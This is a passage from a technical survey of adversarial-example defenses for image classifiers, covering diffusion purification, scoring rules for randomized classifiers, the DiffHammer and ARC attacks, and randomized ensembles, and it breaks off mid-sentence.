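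The 55.82% is probably too high. One run of the defense takes 470 denoising steps, but the surrogate behind this figure takes only seven and leaves out five of the eight rounds. Lee and Kim tried six surrogates and reported the strongest, which is better than relying on one. But all six were far shorter than the defense, and against DiffPure even a surrogate with a fifth of the real steps weakened the attack. A test with checkpointed gradients would settle the question, though each gradient would take nearly five times as long as one through DiffPure.

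ADBM, the defense that Li and colleagues propose, has stronger evidence behind it because they tested it with full gradients. They argue that DiffPure uses a network trained to remove Gaussian noise from clean images, whereas a purifier receives images that also contain an adversarial perturbation. They therefore continue training the diffusion model on inputs of the form

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon+c_t\,\epsilon_a,\qquad c_t=\frac{\bar\alpha_T}{1-\bar\alpha_T}\cdot\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

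Here *x*₀ is the clean image, ε is the Gaussian noise, εₐ is an adversarial perturbation, and *ᾱ*ₜ corresponds to α at step *t*. With *T* = 100 noising steps and the usual schedule, the coefficient *c*ₜ is 0.95 at the noisiest step, 0.26 halfway through and zero at the end. The network thus learns to remove the perturbation gradually along with the noise, ending with the clean image.

Li and colleagues report that ADBM improves robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 4.4 percentage points over DiffPure, with similar clean accuracy. They also report that it outperforms adversarial training against types of attack not used to train either method. Because ADBM is trained on adversarial perturbations, it is partly a form of adversarial training, applied to the purifier instead of the classifier.

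A gain of 4.4 points is plausible, but it is small compared with the 27.5 points that DiffPure lost when gradients were computed differently. The same attack may also come closer to its optimum against one purifier than the other. Repeating the comparison with shared noise would help to separate the possible causes. If ADBM kept its lead, the training would have made the purifier itself harder to fool, but a lead that appeared only with fresh noise could come from noisier gradients.

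## Scoring a classifier whose answers vary

Most evaluations of diffusion purification purify each attacked image once and check whether the classifier gets it right, as Kassis, Hengartner and Yu point out in *DiffBreak* (2024). The same image might get a different answer with new noise, so robust accuracy depends on how many noise draws the evaluator takes and on what counts as a failure. These choices can change the result by tens of percentage points on the same attacked images.

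### Four scoring rules

Let *p*ⱼ be the chance that a single draw classifies attacked image *j* correctly, and let *S* be the number of images. The common rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{draw}}&=\frac1S\sum_j p_j &&\text{(per-draw accuracy)},\\
A_{\text{vote}}&=\frac1S\sum_j \Pr\big[\mathrm{mode}(c_1,\dots,c_K)=y_j\big] &&\text{(majority vote of }K),\\
A_{\text{soft}}&=\frac1S\sum_j \mathbf 1\big[\arg\max_c \mathbb E[F_c(x_j)]=y_j\big] &&\text{(averaged softmax)},\\
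A_{N}&=\frac1S\sum_j p_j^{\,N} &&\text{(no failure in }N\text{ tries)}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here *c*₁, …, *c*_K are the answers on *K* draws, and *F*_c is the probability that one draw gives to class *c*. With two classes and an odd *K*, an image wins the vote with probability

$$\sum_{i=(K+1)/2}^{K}\binom Ki p^i(1-p)^{K-i}.$$

| Correct on one draw | Majority of 11 | Very large vote | No failure in ten tries |
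|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | near 0% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 75% | near 100% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 99.97% | near 100% | 35% |
| 99% | near 100% | near 100% | 90% |

An image that the model classifies correctly on 60% of draws can thus count as almost perfectly safe or almost certainly broken, depending on the scoring rule. The 10-of-10 rule from the resizing tests counts an image as broken only if the model gets it wrong ten times in a row, so this image would count as robust 99.99% of the time.

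The averaged-softmax result depends on the probabilities assigned on each draw as well as on *p*. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one gets a probability of 0.55 on the 60% of draws that are right and 0.05 on the others. Its mean probability is 0.35, so the averaged answer is wrong, although a vote over many draws would be right. With more than two classes, a vote can also succeed when *p* is below one half if the wrong answers are spread over several classes.

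An evaluator can't work out the other scores from per-draw accuracy alone. A model that classifies every image correctly with probability *p* = 0.6 has a per-draw accuracy of 60%, but only 0.6% of images survive ten tries. If the model instead always gets the same 60% of images right and the rest wrong, per-draw accuracy is still 60%, and 60% of images survive ten tries.

### Counting only stable failures

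In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu argue that an attack should count only if it changes the answer that a random defense gives on average. Their purifier is an energy-based model, a network *U* that they train to give realistic images low energy. It repeatedly moves the image towards lower energy and adds noise, a procedure called Langevin sampling:

$$X_{k+1}=X_k-\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k)+\tau Z_k,\qquad Z_k\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

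They take 1,500 steps with τ = 0.01. The noise alone would add up to a standard deviation of 0.39 per pixel, about twelve times the attacker's budget of 8/255, but the energy gradient keeps moving the image back towards realistic ones. After infinitely many steps, the result would not depend on the starting image, so both the perturbation and the original class would be lost. After 1,500 steps, much of the perturbation should be gone, but the image usually still belongs to its original class. Up to 100 steps gave almost no protection, and the benefit leveled off at around 2,000. Purification lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.3% to 84.1%.

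The defense averages the logits from many purified copies. With infinitely many copies, this average would be a deterministic function of the image, and Hill and colleagues treat that function as the real classifier. With about ten copies, many images got different labels from one evaluation to the next, but with about 150 the same images were consistently classified correctly. The attack therefore uses 15 copies to compute each gradient and to check whether the image is misclassified. If it is, the evaluator repeats the check with 150 fresh copies and counts the image as a failure only if it is misclassified again.

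This works well unless the image is close to the decision boundary. Suppose the averaged logits are normally distributed and the 15-copy check wrongly reports a failure 5% of the time. Over 50 attack steps, it would have a 92% chance of doing so at least once, but the 150-copy check would make the same mistake about once in ten million checks. If the first check is wrong 31% of the time, the second is still wrong about 6% of the time. Over 50 steps, the image then has a 59% chance of counting as broken, even though the ideal average classifies it correctly at every step. Hill and colleagues suspect that some of the late successes in attacks with hundreds of steps are due to leftover randomness.

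Hill and colleagues report 54.9% robust accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set after 50 attack steps with five random restarts, compared with 45.8% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and 56.4% for TRADES. The gradients are a bigger concern than the scoring rule, because the attack uses BPDA with the identity function in place of all 1,500 sampling steps. Against GDMP, the guided diffusion purifier, accuracy was about three times as high under BPDA as under surrogate gradients. Hill and colleagues argue that their sampling process is slightly chaotic, so small changes to the image grow during sampling and gradients become uninformative. They count this as a strength, but by the usual definition it is gradient masking, and the averaged classifier may still have adversarial examples that this attack could not find.

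Their scoring rule is correct for a system that actually averages 150 copies. On the graphics card they used, 1,500 steps on 100 images took about 13 seconds, so one decision based on 150 copies would take about 20 seconds. A defender who used 15 copies to save time could not rely on the 54.9% figure.

### Resubmission and fixed seeds

An attacker may need a randomized classifier to fail only once, and may be free to submit the same image repeatedly. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call the resulting weakness the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker doesn't have to optimize anything between tries and needs to see only the predicted label.

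Their formal argument compares a random classifier with a deterministic version that uses one fixed draw. If *q* is the accuracy of the deterministic version, they claim that *p*ᴺ ≤ *q* for every image. That can't hold image by image, because the fixed draw may happen to be one that misclassifies an image with *p* = 0.6, which makes *q* zero. The inequality does hold on average over images and over the choice of the fixed draw:

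$$\mathbb E[p^N]\le\mathbb E[p]=\mathbb E[q].$$

The equality also requires that the attacked image does not depend on the fixed draw. An attacker who knows the seed can optimize the image against that draw and push *q* below *p*. The argument therefore shows only that randomness hurts the defender when the attacker resubmits a finished image.

Lucas and colleagues tested this with randomized smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, sorted the answers into groups of *n*, and took a majority vote in each group. The random version fell further below the fixed-seed version with each additional try, even at *n* = 100. Voting delays such failures but doesn't rule them out. In the two-class example with *p* = 0.6, a vote of 101 answers fails about 2% of the time, and the probability that at least one of a hundred such votes fails is almost 90%. The test images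 weren't adversarial, so the experiment measures how often ordinary errors occur when classification is repeated.

Lucas and colleagues then ran PGD against random and fixed-seed versions of three defenses. The two versions of smoothing were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies. The two versions of an energy-based defense, a different one from Hill and colleagues', performed nearly identically. DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with one fixed seed, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% in its original, random form. They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising itself.

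*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes the opposite, that these purifiers mainly rely on randomness to avoid effective attack directions and may have little ability to remove perturbations. The evidence favors this view. Exact gradients reduce DiffPure's accuracy to about 46%, so an attack that leaves it at 88% is far too weak and may be unable to use a known seed. In the later shared-noise test on CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew the noise cut accuracy to less than half of what remained under EOT. Lucas and colleagues also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, although its usual sampler draws more noise at every denoising step. If their seed fixed only the initial noise, the "deterministic" version was still partly random.

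Lucas and colleagues' argument about evaluators doesn't depend on that comparison. With a deterministic model, an evaluator can search for adversarial examples by brute force, because each point has only one answer. They picked between one and six directions in image space, tested every point on a grid within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, and ran PGD in the same small space. On an undefended network, the grid found 98% of the vulnerable images found by any method, while PGD found 92% with one start and all of them with 20. On a *k*-winners-take-all network, the grid found 95%, but PGD found only 63% with one start and 91% with 20. This gap exposes masked gradients without the need for another gradient attack. Testing a few directions out of 3,072 reveals little about the model's overall robustness, but it is enough to show that PGD misses adversarial examples.

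### When the draws disagree

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) combine the resubmission rule with a new attack on diffusion purifiers. They argue that EOT can fail because different draws require different perturbations, and the averaged gradient then leads to one that works against few of them.

A one-dimensional example shows how. Suppose 60% of draws fail when the perturbation *r* is within 0.5 of +1, and the other 40% fail when it is within 0.5 of −1. If the losses are −(*r* − 1)² and −(*r* + 1)², their average is highest at *r* = 0.2, where no draw fails. An attacker who ignored the smaller group would choose *r* = 1 and succeed on 60% of draws. Maximizing the average failure rate would also lead to *r* = 1, so averaging the losses causes the problem. Wang and colleagues' theorem is less direct. It compares the combined loss of both groups with the loss of one group alone,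 and a higher loss on one group doesn't guarantee a higher overall failure rate.

Their attack, DiffHammer, tries to find the largest set of draws that share a weakness. Each iteration works as follows:

1. It purifies the image ten times and classifies the results, which also scores the perturbation from the previous iteration.
2. Using a linear approximation of each loss, it looks for one shift of the purified images that would make as many draws as possible fail. Each draw gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to how likely it is to fail under that shift.
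3. It adds up the classifier's gradients at the purified images using these weights.
4. It sends the sum back through a single representative purification instead of all ten.
5. It blends the result with the previous gradient and takes an ordinary attack step.

The fourth step, gradient grafting, assumes that the purifier's derivatives are similar across draws. It cuts computation roughly tenfold, and full gradients would have lowered DiffPure's per-draw accuracy by only another 3.5 points.

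The tests used 512 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. LM, the third defense, adjusts the image to raise its likelihood under a diffusion model. Each table cell gives per-draw accuracy, then the share of images classified correctly on all ten draws.

| Defense | No attack | PGD with EOT | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 91.0% / 76.6% | 52.7% / 31.1% | 42.5% / 22.7% |
| GDMP | 93.3% / 83.8% | 49.4% / 36.9% | 41.6% / 27.5% |
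| LM | 87.8% / 74.6% | 18.0% / 9.4% | 16.2% / 8.0% |

Even without an attack, DiffPure misclassified 23.4% of images at least once in ten tries, so part of the resubmission risk is ordinary error. Under DiffHammer, *p* varied greatly between images. If every image had *p* = 0.425, almost none would be classified correctly in all ten tries, but 22.7% were.

Resubmission also affects how an adversarially trained classifier compares with and without image purification. One such network had a robust accuracy of 60.0% by itself. When DiffPure purified its inputs, its robust accuracy was about 52% per draw and 35% if the attacker could submit each image ten times. Resubmitting an image to the network alone would not help the attacker, because its answer never changes.

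An evaluator who wants the score for *M* tries should take at least *M* draws. From a single draw, an image with *p* = 0.6 looks either perfectly safe or broken, which averages to 60% instead of the true ten-try figure of 0.6%. If *n* of *N* draws fail and *N* ≥ *M*, an unbiased estimate is

$$\binom{N-n}{M}\Big/\binom NM,$$

the share of ways to pick *M* of the draws without including a failure. Two failures in 20 draws give 23.7% for ten tries, whereas simply raising the observed 90% to the tenth power gives 34.9%.

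Kassis and colleagues dispute how much the selective attack contributes. They report that DiffHammer's code takes images from the defense's small denoising steps but computes gradients for larger ones, which corrupts the gradients. They reran the attacks with exact gradients on 256 images, using AutoAttack as the standard of comparison:

| Defense | Attack | No failure in ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
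| DiffPure | AutoAttack | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| | DiffHammer | 10.2% | 38.3% |
| GDMP | AutoAttack | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| | DiffHammer | 7.8% | 25.4% |

They conclude that selecting draws is unnecessary once the gradients are exact, because the attack can steer the purifier. They attribute small differences in the ten-try scores to random variation. But DiffHammer's seven-point lead on DiffPure is 18 of 256 images, or about 2.3 standard errors, which is harder to dismiss. A selective attack concentrates on some draws at the expense of others, so it may do better when one failure is enough and lose that advantage when most draws have to fail. The DiffPure results fit this explanation, but on GDMP, DiffHammer had no advantage even when one failure was enough, and it was clearly worse under the vote.

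### Selection error

An attack produces a long series of perturbed images, and the evaluator has to pick one to score. If the evaluator picks it based on the model's random answers, the defense will tend to look weaker on that image than it is. Suppose there are 100 images, each of which the model classifies correctly with probability *p* = 0.6, and the evaluator tests each one ten times and keeps the one with the fewest correct answers. The model will typically have classified that image correctly only twice in ten draws, but on fresh draws it will be correct 60% of the time.

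An attack that stops at the first misclassification causes the same problem, as AutoAttack did against random transformations. Counting the returned images as broken makes the defense look too weak. Testing them again can make it look too strong, because the attack stopped before finding a perturbation that reliably fools the classifier.

DiffHammer's algorithm returns the lowest score from any iteration. Wang and colleagues point out that each evaluation uses draws the attack has not yet used, which prevents it from tailoring an image to the draws used to score it. Selection error remains, because the lowest of many noisy scores is still too low on average.

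The ten-try figures from Kassis and colleagues have a similar problem. They check ten draws at each of up to 100 steps and stop at the first success, so an image may be tested on as many as 1,000 draws. If the model is right 99.9% of the time at every step, the probability that it is right on all 1,000 draws is 37%, compared with 99% for ten tries on one finished image. Voting reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. For an image with *p* = 0.8, the probability that at least six of ten answers are wrong is only 0.6% at any one step, but the probability that this happens at least once in 100 steps is 47%.

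The remedy is to choose the image using one set of draws and score it using a new set. The attack should also continue after the first failure. Hill and colleagues largely achieve this by confirming failures with 150 fresh copies, although repeated confirmations give a borderline image several chances to fail.

### Error from a small test set

The choice of test images adds uncertainty that more attack steps or EOT samples cannot remove. If the evaluator makes one random draw for each of *S* images and measures accuracy *a*, the standard error is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*S*). At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin is about ±6.1 points for 256 images, ±4.3 for 512 and ±1.0 for the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000.

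Drawing *N* times per image helps only with part of this. The variance of estimated per-draw accuracy is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{S}+\frac{\mathbb E[p(1-p)]}{N\,S}.$$

More draws shrink the second term but not the first, which comes from differences between images. If the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one draw to ten reduces the margin for 512 images from 4.3 points to 2.7, and infinitely many draws would only reduce it to 2.5. If each image is either always right or always wrong, extra draws don't reduce the margin.

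Comparing two attacks on the same images can be more precise than using separate sets, because the uncertainty then comes only from images on which the results differ. Suppose that, in a set of 512 images, one attack breaks 30 that the other misses and misses 18 that the other breaks. The gap is then 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.4. With two separate sets of 512, the standard error would be about three points near 50% accuracy. Papers that compare attacks should report how many images the attacks disagree on, because this number can't be worked out from the accuracies alone. Kassis and colleagues do give one gap as a number of images, noting that DiffHammer's 1.17-point lead over AutoAttack under majority voting is only three images out of 256.

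### Matching the rule to the deployment

Per-draw accuracy suits a system that answers each input once, with new randomness, when the attacker cannot usefully try again. It also suits cases where harm is proportional to the number of errors, as when a filter checks a million different posts once each. Its main advantage is that it directly measures the expected share of errors, without assuming anything about how persistent the attacker is.

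If the deployed system takes a majority vote or averages outputs for every input, the evaluator should score that combined result. Testing single draws would penalize the defense for errors that users never see. The evaluator should use the same number of draws as the real system and combine them the same way, since errors that change the result of a small vote can leave a larger vote unchanged. The evaluator should also test a vote against other kinds of perturbation. Kassis and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a 128-draw vote on CIFAR-10 to about 3% or less with smooth, low-frequency changes. They limited these changes by a measure of perceptual similarity instead of an ℓ∞ budget, so the figure isn't comparable with the ones above.

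When a single success is valuable to an attacker, the evaluator should count a defense as broken if it fails on any of *N* tries, where *N* is the number of attempts the system allows. Wang and colleagues give the example of a laboratory whose face recognition system allows five attempts. If the system takes a vote on each attempt, the evaluator should measure the probability that the vote is correct all five times.

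Kassis and colleagues argue that attackers sending spam, phishing and similar material can often retry without limit. Repeated queries to chatbots raise the same problem. In these cases no fixed *N* is right, because any image with *p* below 1 will eventually get through. The expected number of tries, 1/(1 − *p*), is more informative. It is 2.5 when *p* = 0.6 and 100 when *p* = 0.99. A defender can compare it with the cost of each attempt and the chance of noticing the repetition.

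## Randomized ensembles against deterministic classifiers

A randomized ensemble draws one of a few classifiers for each query. If it has only two or three members, an attacker can run them all and compute the average gradient exactly, so there is no sampling noise and a larger *m* cannot improve the attack. In 2020, such an ensemble seemed to be 13 percentage points more robust on CIFAR-10 than ordinary adversarial training. In 2022, a different attack removed this advantage, because the exact average gradient had been the wrong direction to follow.

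### The game and the order of play

The defender chooses classifiers *f*₁, …, *f*_M and the probabilities *q*₁, …, *q*_M of drawing them. The attacker knows both and picks a perturbation δ from the allowed set 𝒮 for each image. Only then does the defender draw a classifier. The attacker's payoff is the expected error, so the adversarial risk of a single classifier *f* and of a mixture *q* is

$$R(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\mathbf 1\{f(x+\delta)\ne y\}\Big],\qquad R(q)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf 1\{f_i(x+\delta)\ne y\}\Big].$$

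Robust accuracy, scored per draw, is one minus this risk. The maximum is outside the sum because the attacker must choose one δ before the draw.

Suppose the input is a single number, *x* = 0, with correct label +1 and a budget of 1. Two classifiers answer +1 when their scores are positive, and their scores at *x* + δ are

$$f_1=1-2\delta,\qquad f_2=1+2\delta.$$

A δ above 0.5 fools only *f*₁, and a δ below −0.5 fools only *f*₂. This is the children's game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The result depends on who commits to what before the other moves:

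| Order of play | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The defender fixes one classifier, then the attacker picks δ | 0% |
| The defender fixes equal probabilities, then the attacker picks δ | 50% |
| The attacker fixes one δ, then the defender picks a classifier | 100% |
| The attacker fixes equal probabilities for +1 and −1, then the defender picks a classifier | 50% |
| The attacker sees which classifier the defender drew | 0% |

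Each classifier is useless alone, but choosing between them at random gives a defense that works half the time, provided that the attacker doesn't know which one was chosen. However, the two scores average to 1 for every δ, so a deterministic classifier that uses their average is never wrong in this example.

### How the exact average can mislead

At δ = 0, the cross-entropy losses of *f*₁ and *f*₂ have slopes of +0.54 and −0.54, which average to zero. PGD that starts from the original input never moves, so the robust accuracy measured with EOT is 100%, when the true figure is 50%. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) uses this construction, with any number of inputs, to prove that PGD on the expected loss can miss an adversarial example.

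A random start solves the problem in this case, because the mean loss rises in both directions away from zero. It doesn't help an attacker who averages the scores, because the mean score is flat everywhere.

In a second example, the averaged attack fails for a reason that is harder to fix and also affects averaged attacks on diffusion purifiers. Let the input have two coordinates, with an ℓ2 budget of 1, and let the two decision boundaries lie 0.8 from the input in perpendicular directions. Each score equals the remaining distance to its boundary.

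| Perturbation of length 1 | Mean loss | Members fooled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards one boundary | 0.58 | One | 50% |
| Halfway between the two directions | 0.65 | None | 100% |

The halfway perturbation covers only 0.71 of the distance towards each boundary, so it fools neither classifier, but it has the highest mean loss of any perturbation within the budget. More steps or restarts would only find it more reliably. Dbouk and Shanbhag explain the general pattern for linear classifiers with weights **w**ᵢ. The gradient of the expected loss is

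$$-y\sum_i q_i\lambda_i\,\mathbf w_i,$$

where λᵢ is the probability that member *i* gives to the wrong label. At each step, PGD therefore attacks an auxiliary linear classifier whose weights are a blend of the members' weights, and the defender may never use any such classifier.

### Boosted adversarial training

The ensemble that prompted this analysis came from a theoretical argument by Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They study two-class problems in which the attacker incurs a penalty for changing an image. In one version, the penalty is a fixed λ between 0 and 1 for every image changed, so the attacker changes an image only if this raises the chance of error by more than λ.

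If neither player may randomize, this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of choices that each player would keep after seeing the other's. The attacker moves images across the decision boundary if they are close enough to it and leaves the rest unchanged. This removes the images that belonged in a strip beside the boundary, so the strip contains only images of the other class. The defender then does better by switching the strip's label, after which the attacker wants to change the attack. This argument depends on the attacker incurring a penalty for changing images. Without one, the attacker may push everything towards the boundary, and the game can then have a trivial equilibrium.

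Their main theorem concerns a mixture that uses any deterministic classifier *h*₁ with probability *a* and otherwise uses *h*₂, the best classifier against the optimal attack on *h*₁. If *a* is less than 1 but larger than both λ and 1 − λ, the mixture has a strictly lower penalized risk than *h*₁. The proof takes *h*₂ to be *h*₁ with the labels in the strip switched. *h*₁ misclassifies some images in the strip even without an attack, and the mixture gets these right whenever it uses *h*₂. The switch also exposes new images to attack, but an attack that fools only *h*₂ succeeds with probability 1 − *a*, which is less than the penalty λ, so the attacker gains nothing by making it.

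This guarantee does not extend to the usual test of robust accuracy, which does not penalize the attacker for changing an image. With λ = 0, the condition requires *a* to be both above 1 and below 1. Without this penalty, an attacker would also use the new attacks on *h*₂ that the proof rules out.

Pinot and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method, boosted adversarial training (BAT):

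1. Train *h*₁ by ordinary adversarial training.
2. Attack the training images with PGD aimed at *h*₁.
3. Train *h*₂ in the normal way on the attacked images.
4. Choose the probabilities by trying several values. They settled on 0.8 for *h*₁ and 0.2 for *h*₂.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, the mixture kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the figures were 40% and 26%. Clean accuracy fell by two or three points. Part of the CIFAR-10 gain came from a different choice of *h*₁. Alone, *h*₁ had 46% accuracy under attack and 77% clean accuracy, so mixing appeared to add nine points to accuracy under attack.

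Their evaluation was careful by the standards of the time. The attack used the exact expectation over both members and took 100 steps from each of three random starts. They tried averaging the logits as well as the losses and kept the more damaging result. Doubling the number of steps did not change the result, the loss had leveled off by the last step, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. None of these checks could show that a perturbation with a lower mean loss might cause more errors.

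### How ARC works

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), goes through the members one at a time and judges each change by the ensemble's expected accuracy instead of its mean loss. For linear classifiers with two classes, it works as follows:

1. It starts with δ = 0 and sorts the members by probability, most likely first.
2. For the next member, it computes the distance ζ to the decision boundary and the unit direction **g** that leads there fastest.
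3. It adds a multiple β of **g** to the current δ and rescales the result to length ε.
4. It keeps this candidate if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not go up, and otherwise returns to the old δ.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 once for each remaining member.

The choice of β makes sure that the candidate fools the member in question whenever that is possible. If *d* is the distance that the current δ has moved the input away from this member's boundary (negative if it has moved closer), the attack uses

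$$\beta=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-\zeta}\,\lvert d+\zeta\rvert+\rho,$$

where ρ is a small positive constant. Rescaling shrinks the combined vector by a factor of at worst ε/(ε + β), since the old δ has length at most ε. After rescaling, the candidate has therefore moved at least ε(β − *d*)/(ε + β) towards the boundary. That exceeds ζ exactly when β is larger than ε(*d* + ζ)/(ε − ζ), which the formula guarantees.

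To complete the consistency proof, suppose every member classifies *x* correctly and some perturbation within the budget fools at least one of them. That member's decision boundary is then less than ε from *x*. When ARC reaches this member, it either has already fooled another or fools this one. Expected accuracy therefore falls below 100% and does not rise afterward.

In the two-coordinate example, ARC moves directly to the first boundary and achieves 50%, the best possible result. In general, though, consistency guarantees only that ARC finds some damaging perturbation, not necessarily the worst one, and the proof covers only linear classifiers.

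For neural networks, ARC replaces each member with a linear approximation at the current image, finds the nearest boundary with any other class, and repeats the whole loop for 20 or 50 steps. This requires computing a gradient for every class, which is slow when there are a hundred or a thousand classes. Restricting the search to four classes made ARC more than 14 times faster on CIFAR-100 without weakening the attack.

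### What the attack found

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own BAT ensembles, which choose the adversarially trained member with a probability of about 0.9. The table gives robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. "Single" is the adversarially trained member alone.

| Dataset | Single, PGD | Single, ARC | Ensemble, PGD on the expected loss | Ensemble, ARC |
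|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

ARC lowered the ensembles' accuracy by 14 to 20 points. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the ensembles are more vulnerable than the single network, by about five points on CIFAR-10, but this compares the single network under PGD with the ensemble under ARC. When both are attacked with ARC, the gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 1.7 points, and the ensemble is three points more accurate on SVHN. Under ℓ2 attacks, also with ARC for both, the ensemble was three to six points less accurate on all four datasets.

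The SVHN lead is almost certainly an artifact. The second member has a robust accuracy of zero on every one of these ℓ∞ tests, so an attacker can fool it on any image. Let *r* be the robust accuracy of the first member and *q*₁ its probability. An attacker who fools the first member wherever possible, and the second member everywhere else, leaves an accuracy of at most

$$q_1 r+(1-q_1)(1-r).$$

With *r* = 49.01% and *q*₁ = 0.9, that is 49.2%, and no choice of *q*₁ brings it above 51%. ARC left 52.01%, so it must have missed successful perturbations it had found when attacking the members separately.

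The same calculation would have shown that the original claim was wrong, without a new attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD against each member separately gives an upper bound of 46.5% on robust accuracy, while the reported figure from PGD on the expected loss was 61.10%. If the second member of the ensemble of Pinot and colleagues was as fragile as the ones Dbouk and Shanbhag trained, the bound for that ensemble, with *r* = 46% and *q*₁ = 0.8, is 47.6%, compared with the reported 55%. An evaluator of any small ensemble can run this check with little computation by attacking each member alone and keeping the most damaging perturbation for each image.

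The averaged attack may have done so badly because a perturbation with a higher mean loss does not necessarily cause more errors. A fragile member can reach a very high cross-entropy and so draw the attack away from the member that answers most queries. Consistent with this, Dbouk and Shanbhag found that attacking only the first member worked better than any averaged attack when that member was chosen with probability 0.8 or more.

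Random starts slightly weakened the averaged attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the attack rose from 61.10% to 62.80% with one random start and to 62.95% with the best of ten, chosen by highest expected loss. As in the two-coordinate example, maximizing the expected loss more successfully produced fewer errors.

They also built ensembles from networks trained in other ways. DVERGE trains several networks to have different weaknesses. Each of three such networks withstood about 87% of the attacks made for the others, but none withstood attacks aimed at itself. An ensemble that chose among the three with equal probability kept 43.36% accuracy under the averaged attack and 14.88% under ARC. If no perturbation could fool two of the three networks at once, accuracy could not fall below about 67% on images that all three classify correctly. Resistance to one another's attacks is therefore weak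 evidence that the networks can withstand a perturbation designed to fool them together.

The averaged attack was much closer to ARC on adversarially trained networks that differed only in their random initialization. Each network had about 62% robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, and mixing eight of them raised this by less than three points.

### How much mixing can gain

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when two classifiers are better together. Every image belongs to one of five groups, depending on which members the attacker can fool within the budget:

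| What the attacker can do | Share of images | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but not both with the same δ | *p*₁ | max(*q*₁, *q*₂) |
| Fool both with the same δ | *p*₂ | 1 |
| Fool only *f*₁ | *p*₃ | *q*₁ |
| Fool only *f*₂ | *p*₄ | *q*₂ |
| Fool neither | *p*₅ | 0 |

The mixture's risk is the weighted sum of the last column. As a function of *q*₁ it consists of two straight pieces that meet at ½, so the lowest point is at 0, ½ or 1. Writing *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the members' own risks, the risk of an equal mixture is

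$$R\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\big)=\tfrac12\,(R_1+R_2-p_1),$$

and this is lower than both *R*₁ and *R*₂ if and only if *p*₁ > |*R*₁ − *R*₂|. The result makes no assumptions about the networks or the shape of the perturbation set, other than that the set is closed and bounded.

An uneven mixture such as 0.9 and 0.1 can therefore never be the only best choice, although Pinot and colleagues had reported one as best after searching over probabilities. BAT is also poorly suited to meeting the condition, because it pairs a fairly robust network with one whose risk is 1. In the CIFAR-10 test, *R*₁ was about 0.54, so mixing would help only if *p*₁ exceeded 46% of all images, or 84% of the images on which the attacker can fool the first member. Even with the largest possible *p*₁, the equal mixture would have 50% robust accuracy, only about four points more than the first member alone.

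Two equally robust classifiers are a better starting point for mixing. If each has a risk of 0.5 and *p*₁ is 0.1, mixing lowers the risk to 0.45. Unless one member's own risk is already less than half the other's, mixing can't lower the risk below half the larger one, so these two classifiers could at best reach 0.25. Similarly, if *M* members have equal risk *R*, an attacker who always targets the member most likely to be chosen ensures a risk of at least *R*/*M*.

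Real networks stay far from these limits because perturbations that fool one network often fool others, which keeps *p*₁ small. By the *R*/*M* argument, an ensemble of eight networks, each with 62% robust accuracy, could conceivably reach 95%, but the measured improvement was under three percentage points.

Dbouk and Shanbhag still see a use for randomized ensembles because they save computation. A deterministic ensemble runs every member on every input, which in recent methods takes four to five times the computation of one network, while a randomized ensemble runs only one member. They propose a training algorithm, BARRE, and report robustness on par with adversarial training and with a deterministic ensemble at a fraction of the computation. This claim about efficiency is more modest than the claim that random choice by itself defeats attackers.

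### Equilibria when both sides randomize

With a finite list of classifiers and perturbations, game theory guarantees an equilibrium in random strategies, as in matching pennies. Real attackers and defenders have infinitely many options. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, extend the result to that case, without a price for attacking. Their attacker may move each image at random within a distance ε, which turns the data distribution *P* into some other distribution *Q*. The defender picks a distribution μ over classifiers θ. They prove that

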